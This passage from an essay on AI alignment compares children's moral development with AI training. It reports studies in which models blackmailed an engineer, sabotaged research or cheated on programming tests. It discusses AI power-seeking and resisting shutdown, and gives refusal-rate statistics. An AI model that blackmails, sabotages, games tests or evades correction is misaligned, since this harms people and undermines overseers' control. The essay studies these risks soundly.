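Soares doubts that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it on helping fish become creatures that understand friendship. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to his book with Yudkowsky, develops this reply. Even committed conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to edit them first. Another AI might grant every human wish, including a wish for the end of humanity, or count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every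 other animal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes. They think that only a narrow range of preferences would amount to caring about people in the right way, and that even a preference in that range probably wouldn't survive the AI's reflection.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to accept that an AI might have some concern for us. Slight concern would be little comfort, though, since most people care slightly about pigs and still buy factory-farmed pork.

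### How human-like safe motives must be

These arguments mostly assume that the AI ends up in charge. In a late 2025 essay, written before he joined the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI needs only to turn down opportunities to seize power, and it could do that for reasons no human would share, while an AI with unlimited power might need almost perfect values.

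He compares this to software that recognises pictures. Such software processes pictures differently from people, and a carefully altered picture can cause it to make mistakes that a person never would. It is still reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike those in its training. Similarly, an AI with odd motives might behave well in every situation it actually meets.

Carlsmith puts most of his hope in motives that concern actions rather than outcomes. An honest person in his sense refuses to lie now, even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI might reject any action that involved resisting shutdown, without caring how the rest of history went. The woman who values her aunt's furniture meets a standard like this. The other heirs need her not to cheat them, but they don't need her to have the right vision for humanity's future.

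An AI with a long-term goal might still look for a way around its own rules. If it won't lie, it might find a way to take power without lying, and the more capable it is, the more such ways it will find. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that wanting something from power isn't enough to make an AI seize it. Its dislike of the means and its fear of failing could outweigh the attraction, especially if people have left it few opportunities.

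He also thinks AI systems have one big advantage over early humans. Early humans couldn't value inclusive fitness because nobody had thought of it yet, but language models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean during pretraining, before developers start to reward either. Knowing what honesty is doesn't make a model honest, but it gives the reward something suitable to strengthen, as when the girl is already thinking about her playmate when her father praises her.

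Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard but learn nothing from the times models behave well in new situations. The complaint is fair, though the good behaviour doesn't reassure him much. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

### Rewarding good behaviour in AI models

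Researchers can now test some of this directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The rewards applied to only 5% of the training data, and that 5% consisted of realistic conversations on subjects from medicine to engineering. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it ordinary.

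The researchers then gave both models 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The model with the extra rewards did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was about nine percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on only three.

The researchers also ran a harder test of whether lessons on one subject would carry over to others. They trained another model in which the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one, the model faced programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Its score for not cheating was 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary model. Learning only to give careful medical advice wouldn't explain that improvement.

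Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried rewarding general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, in the same 5% of conversations. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original rewards. Eisenberg and colleagues similarly found that sharing on request predicted little about later kindness. Another, simpler explanation is that rewarding honesty produces more honesty than rewarding something else.

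To see whether the good behaviour would last, the researchers tried to undo it by training the model to give bad medical advice. For comparison, they did the same to a version from before any reinforcement. The table shows how far each version's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Without reinforcement | With rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
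| General misbehaviour | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about its aims and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad health advice, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour in the model with the special rewards. This is close to what shard theory would predict if the rewards had built values that resist later training. But the comparison can't show that these rewards in particular were responsible, because, as the researchers say, a lot of reinforcement of any sort might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

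The model also became more cautious. It refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the ordinary model refused 13% and 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's experiments come closer to the difference between obeying a parent and understanding her. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used made-up situations in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging someone's research. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did the wrong thing in 22% of them. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

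| Extra training | Amount of text (millions of tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect until the examples included the reasons for it. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person who faced a temptation that Claude did not worked about as well as the largest set of examples, with less than 1/28 of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial, and misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how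 Claude should act and why.

The Claude model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

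This resembles Hoffman's case that parents should explain rather than threaten, and Kochanska's contrast between willing and prompted obedience. Stories also helped Claude, somewhat as a generous example helped Rushton's schoolchildren. After training on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution, Claude's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The likeness may be superficial. The explanations Hoffman describes work by making a child feel guilty about a boy in tears, and the experiment doesn't show that Claude felt anything comparable. Claude also wrote its "reasons" for the user, and they may differ from whatever made it act. It could have learned only to produce admirable explanations, as a child can learn to say sorry without meaning it. But then its behaviour in the broader audit would probably have improved less.

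Some of Claude's good conduct also depended on which character it thought it was playing. It misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren were honest in one test and cheated in the next, but their identity didn't change between tests.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like situations makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. They also see a risk that a model will memorise the constitution without internalising it, like a child who can recite a rule but doesn't follow it.

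None of these experiments taught a weak model to be kind, then stopped teaching it and made it vastly more capable. The closest equivalent to growing up was the reinforcement Claude received after training on the stories and documents. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits lasted and that its behaviour kept improving. But a comparison model that wasn't trained on the stories and documents also improved during reinforcement, so the reinforcement was presumably still teaching good behaviour, as if the father of the girl with the grapes were still praising her.
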